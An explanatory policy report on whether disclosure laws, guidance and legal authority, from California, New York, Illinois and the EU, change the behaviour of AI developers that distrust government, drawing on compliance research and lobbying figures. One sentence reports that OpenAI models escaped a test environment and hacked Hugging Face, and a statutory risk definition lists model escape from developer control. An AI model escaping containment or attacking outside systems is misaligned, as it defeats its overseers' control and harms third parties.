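# Do disclosure rules, guidance and legal authority work on AI developers who distrust government?

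## What are information and authority tools, and which ones apply to AI developers?

Governments use policy tools, also called policy instruments, to get people and organisations to do things they would not otherwise do. Speed limits, tax credits and public health leaflets are all policy tools. Until recently, few of these tools applied directly to the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and almost 150 that became law. Many of these deal with particular uses of AI, such as faked campaign videos or biased hiring software. A smaller group targets the developers themselves, mostly by making them publish documents about their models. The American federal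 government and the European Union have also added rules and advice.

A developer that distrusts a government may react differently to its recommendations than to its orders, so it helps to distinguish the tools before assessing how well they work.

### Four tools of government

In *Tools of Government* (1983), the British political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the means open to any government into four groups: nodality, authority, treasure and organisation. Nodality is a government's position as a node in many information networks, where it hears a lot and can make itself heard. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (International Public Policy Association, 2017) defines authority as the legitimate legal or official power to command or prohibit. Treasure is money, or goods that a government can exchange like money. Organisation is the people and skills that it can put to work directly.

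In *Christopher Hood* (2025), a memoir of Hood, Page and McLean explain that governments can use each of these tools as an "effector", to change what happens in the world, or as a "detector", to find out what is happening. Hood's idea of authority therefore includes the power to demand information as well as to give binding instructions. Demands for information matter a great deal in AI, because developers know far more about their unreleased models than any official does.

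Governments also use treasure and organisation in AI policy. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told officials to look for grant money for AI security tools and to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. But these tools depend little on a developer's opinion of the government. A company will sell to an agency it dislikes as long as it expects payment, and officials who test a publicly released model on their own computers hardly need its maker's goodwill. Information and authority depend much more on what the recipient thinks of the sender, so this report covers only those two.

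An information tool is a government's attempt to change behaviour by publishing information or guidance, or by making others disclose information. An authority tool is a use of legal power to require, forbid, license, investigate or punish. Disclosure laws fall into both categories. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), which applies Hood's scheme to AI policy, lists mandatory impact assessments under both nodality and authority and calls them hybrids. A law that makes a developer publish its safety plans is also a hybrid, because it uses legal authority to force publication, but much of its intended effect comes later, when researchers, journalists, customers and the company's own staff read the plans.

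### What each tool assumes about motives

Hood's scheme classifies tools without explaining why people respond to them. Hood knew this, and Page and McLean report that he doubted the scheme had much practical use beyond making sense of a complicated subject. The American political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram explain motives better in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* (1990). They argue that every tool rests on an assumption about why people are not already doing what the government wants. People may think that no law directs them to act, lack a reason or the means to act, or disagree with the values behind the policy. The problem may also be so uncertain that nobody knows what people should do.

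Schneider and Ingram match a type of tool to each obstacle:

- **Authority tools** assume that people obey out of duty. Their example is the driver who stops at a red light in the dead of night with no other car in sight.
- **Incentive tools** assume that people weigh gains against losses. Grants belong here, and so do fines and prison.
- **Capacity tools** supply information, training or resources, on the assumption that people will choose the right course once they know about it and can afford it.
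- **Symbolic and hortatory tools** appeal to people's values, as anti-drug slogans do.
- **Learning tools** suit problems that nobody yet understands. They leave people wide discretion to experiment and ask them to draw lessons from the results.

Most measures aimed at AI developers mix several of these tools. A government manual on testing models for dangerous abilities is a capacity tool, designed for developers who want help. A minister's appeal to put safety first is hortatory, and will probably have little effect on a company with different priorities. The American state laws that require each developer to write its own safety plan are in large part learning tools, since they leave the choice of danger thresholds and precautions largely to the company.

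Schneider and Ingram class fines as incentives, not authority. This report uses "authority tool" to cover both a law and its penalty, because in everyday speech they are one thing, but the distinction is still useful. A company may obey a rule because it feels obliged to or because the penalty would cost more than compliance. Distrust of the government can weaken the sense of obligation without changing what the penalty or compliance would cost.

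The fines in the newest American law are small relative to the revenue of the companies it regulates most heavily. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Repeated violations would cost more, and bad publicity might cost more still, but a law with penalties of this size has to rely on something besides fear of the fine.

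### Credibility and legitimacy

A speaker has credibility if its audience believes that its statements are true and that it will carry out its threats and keep its promises. If a federal agency warns a developer that its model can break into bank networks, but the developer suspects the agency of exaggerating for political reasons, the warning lacks credibility even if it is accurate. Promises can lack credibility too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and exempts those reports from public records requests. A developer that doubts the state can keep the reports secret may send a less detailed one.

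Legitimacy is whether the companies under a regulator accept that it has a right to their obedience. This is perceived legitimacy, which depends on what people believe. People often confuse it with normative legitimacy, which is whether an authority deserves obedience by some standard, such as democratic election or respect for rights. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the perceived sense, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri is writing about the power of AI systems over the public, but the definition fits a regulator's power over a company just as well. In an earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri quotes the constitutional lawyer Richard Fallon, for whom such a belief confers legitimacy "whether warranted or not".

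A developer's executives might think, for example, that Illinois has no business setting rules for models that people use all over the country. An elected legislature passed the act, which gives it a fair claim to normative legitimacy, but it would have little perceived legitimacy inside that company. The opposite can also happen, when an industry is content with a regulator that has stopped serving the public. From here on, "legitimacy" means perceived legitimacy unless otherwise stated, because a company acts on its own beliefs about a regulator.

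The political theorist David Beetham, whom Abiri also quotes, says that rulers who lack legitimacy must use coercion much more widely, which takes a lot of resources, and that their power can collapse quickly because only force defends it. An AI regulator would face this burden early, because officials need access and technical skill to check how a company tested an unreleased model, and developers have most of both.

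### Safety frameworks and system cards

Much of the new law concerns two kinds of document that developers were already publishing voluntarily. One is the safety framework, which explains how a developer will test its models for severe risks and respond to any it finds. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In rough outline, the developer names the abilities that worry it, such as expert help with biological weapons, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models against those thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer promises to apply specified safeguards or to hold the model back until they are ready.

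The Illinois General Assembly gives the document a legal definition, under the name "frontier AI framework": written technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk, in turn, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definition covers only three routes to such an incident:

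- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its use of outside testers and the security of its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The act does not specify where the company must set the thresholds.

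A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's report on one model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. Illinois requires a "transparency report" with each new frontier model and lets a system card serve as that report. Every frontier developer must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Outsiders can then check whether the tests in the system card match those the developer promised in its framework. Developers may limit this comparison by redacting material to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they remove.

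These documents also show why compliance can be formal or substantive. Formal compliance means doing what the text of a rule requires, and substantive compliance means changing conduct in the way the rule was meant to change it. A developer might publish a framework with thresholds so high that no model will ever reach them. If it then followed the framework to the letter and released everything on schedule, but changed nothing about how it works, its compliance would be only formal. Another developer might test a dangerous model thoroughly, delay its release by two months to fix what it found, and then publish the system card a week late. It would have broken the rule but done most of what the lawmakers wanted.

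### The instruments in late 2026

Most of the US state laws in the table below apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois counts later fine-tuning towards that total. California's AB 2013 applies more broadly to makers of generative AI and concerns their training data.

| Instrument | Type of tool | Binding? | Who enforces it | When it applies |
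|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Information, backed by authority | Yes | California attorney general | From 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Information, backed by authority | Yes | No enforcer named; unfair-competition law is the likely route | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Information, backed by authority | Yes | New York attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
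| Illinois SB 315 | Information, backed by authority | Yes | Illinois attorney general | State filing from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Authority, including disclosure duties | Yes | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for those models | Information (guidance) | No, signing is optional | Nobody directly | Since July 2025 |
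| US technical guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Information (guidance) | No | Nobody | Since January 2023 |
| Executive Order 14409, framework for early government access to models | Information, by request | No | Nobody | Signed 2 June 2026; framework due within 60 days |

Lawyers disagree a little about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as largely harmonised, and as a national standard in practice because developers offer the same models everywhere. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe a growing patchwork, mainly because only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The basic duty to publish is similar enough across the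 three laws that a developer's attitude to one probably carries over to the others.

The column on binding force also needs some care, because guidance can acquire legal force indirectly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty for an organisation that ignores it. But developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Illinois can similarly designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as demanding as its own rules on incident reporting and audits, and a developer may declare that it will follow that document instead. If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates Illinois law.

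Distrust could weaken these tools in two ways. A developer may ignore a useful testing manual or warning because it does not believe what the government tells it. It may also challenge a rule in court, or publish the least detailed document the law allows, because it does not accept that the government has any right to command it.

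## Which AI developers distrust government, and what do they distrust?

Developers who distrust government may differ in which government they distrust and what they distrust about it. A developer may doubt that a regulator is able to understand and test a model. It may distrust the regulator's motives and think, for example, that officials want publicity more than safety. It may expect officials to use their powers arbitrarily or against companies that criticise them. It may also doubt that the regulator can keep secrets.

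These doubts affect cooperation in different ways. A company that thinks officials are incompetent may still obey their orders, while one that expects officials to abuse their powers may refuse to hand over an unreleased model even if it thinks the government's testers are excellent.

### What developers have said

OpenAI has been the most open about doubting government's competence. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that national bodies can run safety tests that "a state simply cannot do", because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He was referring to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates models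 for national security risks. His argument about testing is reasonable, since few state officials know how to judge a model's advice on nuclear weapons. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and receiving it takes the state much less expertise than testing models would.

Lehane also hinted at a doubt about motives. He wrote that states, "if genuinely interested in safety", should encourage developers to work with the agencies best equipped to test. Investors have used stronger language. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums in federal races. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, wanted to avoid ceding America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super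 PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). But Hunt speaks for a campaign group, which chooses its words to win elections.

Doubts that the government will use its power with restraint mostly concern the White House. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary vetting process for advanced models. Before officials had implemented it, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, quotes a trade group's policy chief asking for a formal process in place of one-off licences. Industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too. An unnamed adviser to several large developers described them as "walking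 on eggshells".

None of those speakers works for a developer, and fear of retaliation may be why. The companies that fear it most have the most reason to keep quiet about it, so public statements probably understate this kind of distrust.

Doubts about whether government can keep reports secret are the hardest to document, because a company that feared leaks would gain little by telling the office that will receive its reports. One of the clearer public statements, Anthropic's (2025) endorsement of SB 53, suggests no such fear. Anthropic listed among the bill's achievements that developers would confidentially give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. It also wanted the law to require more detail about tests and safeguards. Developers may have had less reason to fear leaks because California's law allows redactions, as La Nación's *Artificial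 Intelligence Act* explains.

### The same company, different governments

Anthropic endorsed California's law in September 2025, and by the following June it was in open conflict with the federal executive branch. In the endorsement, Anthropic said that Washington was the better place to regulate frontier AI, but that powerful AI would be developed before Washington reached a consensus. It was objecting there more to the slowness of federal regulation than to the government's authority to regulate.

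Anthropic had mixed feelings about SB 1047, an earlier and more prescriptive California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that the precise tests in the earlier bill would have been too rigid and would soon have gone out of date. Both bills came from California, and Anthropic changed its position because the rule had changed.

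OpenAI at first preferred federal or EU oversight to California's. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 but said it supported federal regulation. A year later Lehane announced that the company would sign the EU's Code of Practice, and said that many of the requirements under discussion in California resembled the code's. He asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. As late as June 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) described OpenAI as wanting regulation only at the federal level.

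Two months later, OpenAI asked California for more regulation. It wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A week after that, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in strong support of a state bill on children's use of companion chatbots.

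The evidence on Meta, xAI and Google is mostly about what they have done, so their reasons are less clear. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI sued California over its training-data law. Yet both joined Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in a White House accord on 29 September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The signatories promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Signing such an accord doesn't take much trust, and refusing might have looked risky to a company worried about export controls.

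Smaller developers, and those that publish their model weights for anyone to download, are harder to classify. Lehane asked California to exempt startups from duties that larger companies can bear more easily, and predicted that companies in China would be unlikely to obey American state laws. But Lehane works for a large competitor, so these statements are poor evidence of what smaller or open-weight developers believe.

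### What AI researchers think

Executives and lobbyists write the letters to governors. Surveys reach a much wider group of people who work on AI, but few of them decide how a company responds to a law.

In a 2019 survey, 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences rated how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

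Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has newer figures. Between August and October 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences. It asked how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The shares answering "not too much" or "none" were:

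| Group | Little or no confidence in government | Little or no confidence in companies |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 53% | 55% |
| Experts at colleges or universities | 56% | 60% |
| Experts at private companies | 48% | 39% |
| US adults | 62% | 59% |

Experts in industry were no more suspicious of government than academics were, and differed mainly in trusting companies more. Pew asked whether the government would regulate "effectively", so the answers mostly measure doubts about competence. One academic told Pew that members of Congress at AI hearings "don't understand it at all". Despite these doubts, about 56% of the experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far.

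The results represent only the people who answered. Pew finished its survey before the 2024 election, so its results don't cover the present administration, whose restraint is now the industry's main worry.

A larger survey suggests that few AI researchers worry most about regulation. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently posted AI papers online. They emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024, and about 7.6% started the questionnaire. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 4.0% mentioned regulation, a category that includes complaints of too little as well as too much. Another 3.9% named the concentration of power in a few hands. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities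 or research organisations, so the results reflect academic opinion more than opinion inside companies such as OpenAI or Meta.

### Political spending for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI industry's campaigning in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him.

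Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give as much again, but withdrew the second gift after the race caused a backlash among OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Meta ran a separate operation through its own super PACs, especially in states considering AI laws or limits on data centres. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* relays a New York Times report that these groups returned part of Meta's money over the summer, which Meta attributed to "adjustments".

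Companies also lobby officials directly. The watchdog group behind POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* added up the federal spending of three AI companies, and Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent more than any other big technology firm in the third quarter of 2026. The latest totals are:

| Spender | What it wants | Total | Source |
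|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | At least $54 million on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Meta, through its own super PACs | Industry-friendly AI rules | $65 million given, $25 million returned | The Daily Beast |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, federal lobbying | Positions vary | About $37 million from January 2024 to September 2026 | POGO |
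| Meta, federal lobbying | Not only AI policy | $5.9 million from July to September 2026 | Gold |

These figures are inexact. Public First supplied its own total. Stan cites an independent tracker that counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, but it covered just House and Senate races, so it left out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. POGO put the three companies' lobbying spending for July to September 2026 at about $7.5 million, but the totals on their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

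Anthropic's share of the election spending is also hard to determine. Public First's nonprofit arm has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from using its donation on elections.

The same donors gave far more to politics in general. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture capitalists behind Leading the Future, gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spent more than $445 million. Those sums went to many causes, so they shouldn't be counted as opposition to AI rules.

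On these numbers, the network that favours regulation slightly outspent the one that opposes it, so the industry is funding both sides. Even Leading the Future wants federal rules. Its donors may distrust state legislatures, or they may expect Congress to demand less of the companies they own.

### Is it distrust or cost?

A company that distrusts a regulator behaves much like one that only finds the rules burdensome. Either will lobby against a new law, look for a friendlier authority and publish as little as it can. A company can also use distrust as an excuse, because telling a governor that the state lacks expertise sounds better than saying the law would delay its next model. A complaint about a regulator is therefore weak evidence of distrust by itself.

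Better evidence comes from cases where trust and cost would lead a company to respond differently. Cost is a poor explanation when a company fights a cheap rule from a body it distrusts, and so is self-interest when it accepts an expensive rule from a body it trusts. It also helps to compare how companies respond when a different authority issues the same rule, or when the same authority rewrites its rule.

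Anthropic's two positions on California bills, an example of a rewritten rule, suggest that it cared about the rule's design. They don't show that it trusted California enough to accept a real burden, because by Anthropic's own account SB 53, which it endorsed, would formalise practices it already followed and so add little burden.

OpenAI's 2025 letter looks more like distrust, since the company accepted the EU's requirements but resisted similar ones from California. However, even a company that fully trusted California's officials could object to the burden of a second set of similar rules. In the announcement that accompanied Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) made such an argument, warning that a patchwork drawn from some 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without improving safety.

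In 2026 OpenAI requested an expensive rule from California, a state whose abilities it had questioned. OpenAI said that its own new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Because it was already paying for them, a legal duty would add less to its expenses than to a rival's. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could form a "moat" around established developers, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, because a month earlier its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's circumstances had changed a great deal since it questioned California's abilities, with no obvious change in the state's competence, so self-interest is a likelier explanation for the shift than new trust in the state.

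The cost of future rules can explain the campaign against Bores, even though Leading the Future spent over eight times the largest fine that Illinois can impose for a first violation. Investors with stakes in many AI companies may fear the laws that would follow the first one, and defeating a prominent sponsor discourages others from sponsoring them.

The nervousness about the White House is the best evidence of real distrust. A company that only disliked an expensive rule would normally complain loudly, as OpenAI did to California. Companies that stay silent because they expect punishment are reacting to the officials themselves. Even here, distrust is hard to separate from self-interest, since export controls are expensive and a leaked incident report can be too. A developer that expects either will count it as a cost of cooperating. A smaller fine would not reduce that cost, but published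 procedures or a believable promise of secrecy might.

Researchers could separate the two motives more clearly by showing compliance staff at AI companies the same draft rule, randomly varying only the agency named at the top, and asking how fully their company would comply.

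## Do firms that distrust a regulator comply less?

A firm can distrust a regulator and still obey all its rules, provided that disobedience costs enough. The effect of distrust therefore depends on the firm's other reasons for complying, and a simple condition helps to keep track of them. A firm complies when

c + k < p(F + R) + d

The left side is what the firm loses by complying, and the right side is what it expects to lose by refusing:

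- c is the cost of complying, such as staff time, testing and delay.
- k is the expected harm from handing over information, for example if a report leaks to a rival.
- p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes a violation.
- F is the fine.
- R is the business and reputation that the firm loses when people hear about the violation.
- d is the felt duty to obey, measured as the money the firm would give up to avoid knowingly breaking the rule.

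Distrust mainly affects d and k. A company that doubts a government's right to command it has a lower d, and one that doubts officials can keep secrets has a higher k. Distrust can also affect p, the extra chance of punishment from breaking the rule. If a company expects officials to punish their critics whether or not those critics comply, complying gives it less protection.

Researchers have found similar motives in companies. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), a study of the trucking industry, distinguishes the likelihood of legal punishment, the risk of a bad reaction from society, and managers' commitment to obeying the law. These correspond roughly to pF, pR and d.

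### A company with $50 billion in revenue

The largest fine for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

The table compares the two fines with two invented compliance costs: $5 million for preparing and publishing documents, and $1 billion for holding back a profitable model.

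| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| Time the company takes to earn it | About 10 minutes | About 11 days |
| Expected fine if p is 10% | $100,000 | $150 million |
| Value of p at which the fine alone justifies a $5 million cost | None | 0.3% |
| Value of p at which the fine alone justifies a $1 billion cost | None | 67% |

A single Californian fine would not make this company spend $5 million, even if the company were certain to be caught. The EU's fine is easily enough to justify doing the paperwork, but it would not be enough on its own to make the company hold back the model unless the company thought it would probably be punished.

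Suppose a leaked report would cost the company $200 million. If the company trusts the regulator and puts the chance of a leak at 1%, k is $2 million. If it distrusts the regulator and puts the chance at 5%, k is $10 million. The extra $8 million is eight times California's largest fine, but small next to an expected EU fine of $150 million. Distrust is therefore more likely to change the company's decision where penalties are weak.

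Bad publicity could deter a company even when the fine is small. If exposure would cost the company 1% of its revenue, or $500 million, a 10% chance of exposure adds $50 million to the expected cost of breaking the law. California's law therefore depends heavily on how likely exposure is and how much it would cost the company.

The condition multiplies p by F, so doubling the chance of a fine should have the same effect as doubling its size. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* offers some support for this. It found that environmental managers at businesses regulated under the Clean Water Act, when given hypothetical choices, were equally sensitive to the size and the likelihood of a fine. The managers' past experience of penalties and the attitudes to environmental protection at their workplaces also mattered.

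### Where the duty to obey comes from

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people's sense of duty depends largely on procedural justice. An authority is procedurally just if it is neutral and consistent, explains its decisions and listens to the people it governs. Tyler accepts that people prefer decisions that benefit them. But *The role of trust in nurturing compliance* (Murphy, 2004) reviews research in which people's acceptance of a decision depended more on the process than on the result. People who believe that an authority is trying to be fair come to trust its motives and accept its decisions over the long term.

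On this theory, a regulator could raise d without changing any penalty. For example, an attorney general who objected to a developer's redactions could, with little effort, explain why in writing and let the developer reply. Abiri draws on Tyler to make the related point that an AI system's decision looks arbitrary to people who cannot understand the reasons for it, even when it is accurate.

Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian psychologist, studies people's attitudes towards an authority, which she calls motivational postures. Committed people believe in the system and want to help it work. Those who capitulate accept the authority's power and do what it wants without much enthusiasm. Resisters doubt the authority's good intentions and want to curb its power, while disengaged people have stopped caring what it thinks. Game-players treat the law as something to get around. A developer whose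 safety framework sets thresholds that can't be reached would be a game-player.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite advise regulators to arrange their sanctions as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up to warnings and fines only if the firm keeps breaking the rules. At the top are the sanctions firms fear most, such as losing a licence. Most cases should end near the base. In terms of the condition, the regulator starts by assuming good faith to avoid damaging d, and keeps p(F + R) in reserve for firms that take advantage. It has little room to escalate if its harshest sanction is a fine worth ten minutes of the firm's revenue.

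In the Austrian psychologist Erich Kirchler's "slippery slope" model of taxation, taxpayers may comply voluntarily because they trust the tax authority, or reluctantly because it has the power to catch and punish them. Either trust or power can keep compliance high even when the other is weak. If both are low, compliance collapses, which gives the model its name. Each can also affect the other, since audits may build trust if they seem fair or destroy it if they seem hostile.

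Kirchler's model and the condition both imply that distrust should matter more when the expected penalty is small. If the expected penalty, p(F + R), is far greater than c + k, the firm will comply even if d falls to zero. If the expected penalty is trivial, a small change in d or k may determine whether the firm complies.

### Tests on taxpayers

Murphy tested whether distrust or self-interest better explains resistance to a regulator by studying people with a lot of money at stake. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of Australians invested in schemes that promoters, and often the investors' own accountants, had sold to them as a legal way to reduce tax. One scheme required A$10,000 in cash and a A$30,000 loan from the scheme's finance company. The investor could then claim a A$40,000 deduction, worth a refund of up to A$19,400, and had to repay the loan only if the business made money.

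In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office rejected deductions claimed by about 42,000 investors and demanded back taxes, interest and penalties. Three and a half years later, more than half of the investors had still not agreed to settle.

Murphy sent a questionnaire to 6,000 randomly chosen investors in 2002 and received 2,292 usable replies, a response rate of 43% after allowing for people who had died, moved or could not take part. On a five-point scale the investors' average trust in the Tax Office was 2.40, compared with 3.03 in an earlier survey of the general population. Murphy then measured how well different attitudes predicted resistance:

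| Predictor | Additional share of variation in resistance explained |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and income | 0% |
| Belief that the Tax Office's decisions were favourable to the investor | 12% |
| Trust in the Tax Office | 23% |

Murphy added trust to the analysis last, so it could explain only the variation that self-interest had left unexplained, but it still explained more than self-interest did. Trust also remained the stronger predictor when Murphy measured self-interest by the amount each investor owed instead of by the question about favourable decisions. Investors' trust depended more on whether they thought the office had treated them fairly than on whether its decisions had favoured them, and the size of their debt did not predict it.

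But Murphy measured resistance by asking investors whether they agreed, for example, that people need to take a stand against the Tax Office. She didn't measure whether they paid. Her questions about trust included whether the office takes advantage of vulnerable people. An angry investor would probably give hostile answers to both sets of questions, so the correlation between distrust and resistance may partly come from measuring the same anger twice.

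Murphy also surveyed the investors after the dispute began, so some may have been using distrust to justify a refusal they had already made. A statistical model showed no significant effect of resistance on trust, but Murphy acknowledged that only measurements taken before and after the dispute could settle the question. Her later paper, *Regulating more effectively* (2005), used surveys from more than one point in time and concluded that threatening taxpayers can undermine the Tax Office's legitimacy, which can affect whether they later comply.

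Murphy describes a survey of 299 American taxpayers by John Scholz and Mark Lubell, which comes a little closer to actual behaviour because it covered paying tax. Those with less trust in government and in other citizens admitted to more non-compliance, though people may not answer such questions honestly.

### Tests on companies

In the study that best fits the question, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai followed 410 Australian nursing homes. Inspectors rated the homes against 31 standards and rated them again about 18 months later. Compliance was more likely to improve if the inspectors had seemed to treat the managers with trust on the first visit. The study covered organisations, used inspectors' ratings instead of the managers' own accounts, and measured trust before the change in compliance.

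The study still has two weaknesses as evidence about distrustful firms. It looked at inspectors' trust in managers, and managers who feel trusted do not necessarily trust the inspectors in return. The inspectors may also have recognised which managers were likely to improve and treated them more warmly.

Braithwaite and Makkai found almost no correlation between nursing homes' compliance and their beliefs about how likely and severe punishment would be. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) cite that result in *Motivating Management* as a reason to doubt that fear of punishment explains most compliance. They then interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in Washington and Ohio about why their companies had reduced pollution.

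The electroplaters were small, with at most 117 employees, and worried a great deal about legal penalties. About 90% thought that fines and prison sentences strongly motivated their industry, and 60% thought they had to comply or close. Yet most also considered the rules legitimate, and about 40% described compliance as the right thing to do. One manager disagreed, saying that owners spent money on the environment to please regulators and "to keep 'em away from us". A distrustful firm might comply in roughly this way, doing enough to avoid attention.

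The smaller and larger chemical companies answered differently. Of the nine with fewer than 1,000 employees, six said fines or jail sentences had affected their behaviour. Most of the larger companies said fines had no important effect. One of their managers called fines "minimal" and worried more that publicity would make the plant look badly run and turn the community against it. Even so, the larger companies treated compliance as a minimum and often went further. *Social license and environmental protection* uses the phrase "social license" for this need to meet society's expectations, whether or not the law requires it.

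These interviews are more useful for comparing F with R than for measuring the effect of distrust, because few of the managers questioned the regulator's right to make rules. Managers may also have preferred to attribute their good conduct to principle or reputation.

A larger survey by the same researchers casts doubt on whether firms calculate p and F at all. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked officials at 233 American firms about a serious penalty that the Environmental Protection Agency had recently publicised in their industry and state. Only 42% recognised the case. Among those willing to guess the fine, 68% underestimated it by a factor of about ten.

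Penalties against other firms still had an effect. About 63% of the firms said that hearing about one had at some time led them to act, usually by reviewing their environmental programmes, and 32% had bought new equipment. But firms that thought a fine was more likely were no more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues suggest that news of a penalty mainly reminds firms to check their existing procedures and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught.

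The reassurance could matter to AI developers because they compete to release models first. A developer may feel some duty to follow a rule as long as its rivals do, but much less if one of them ignores it and gains a month's lead. In that case, weak enforcement would lower d as well as p, even at a company with no particular distrust of the government.

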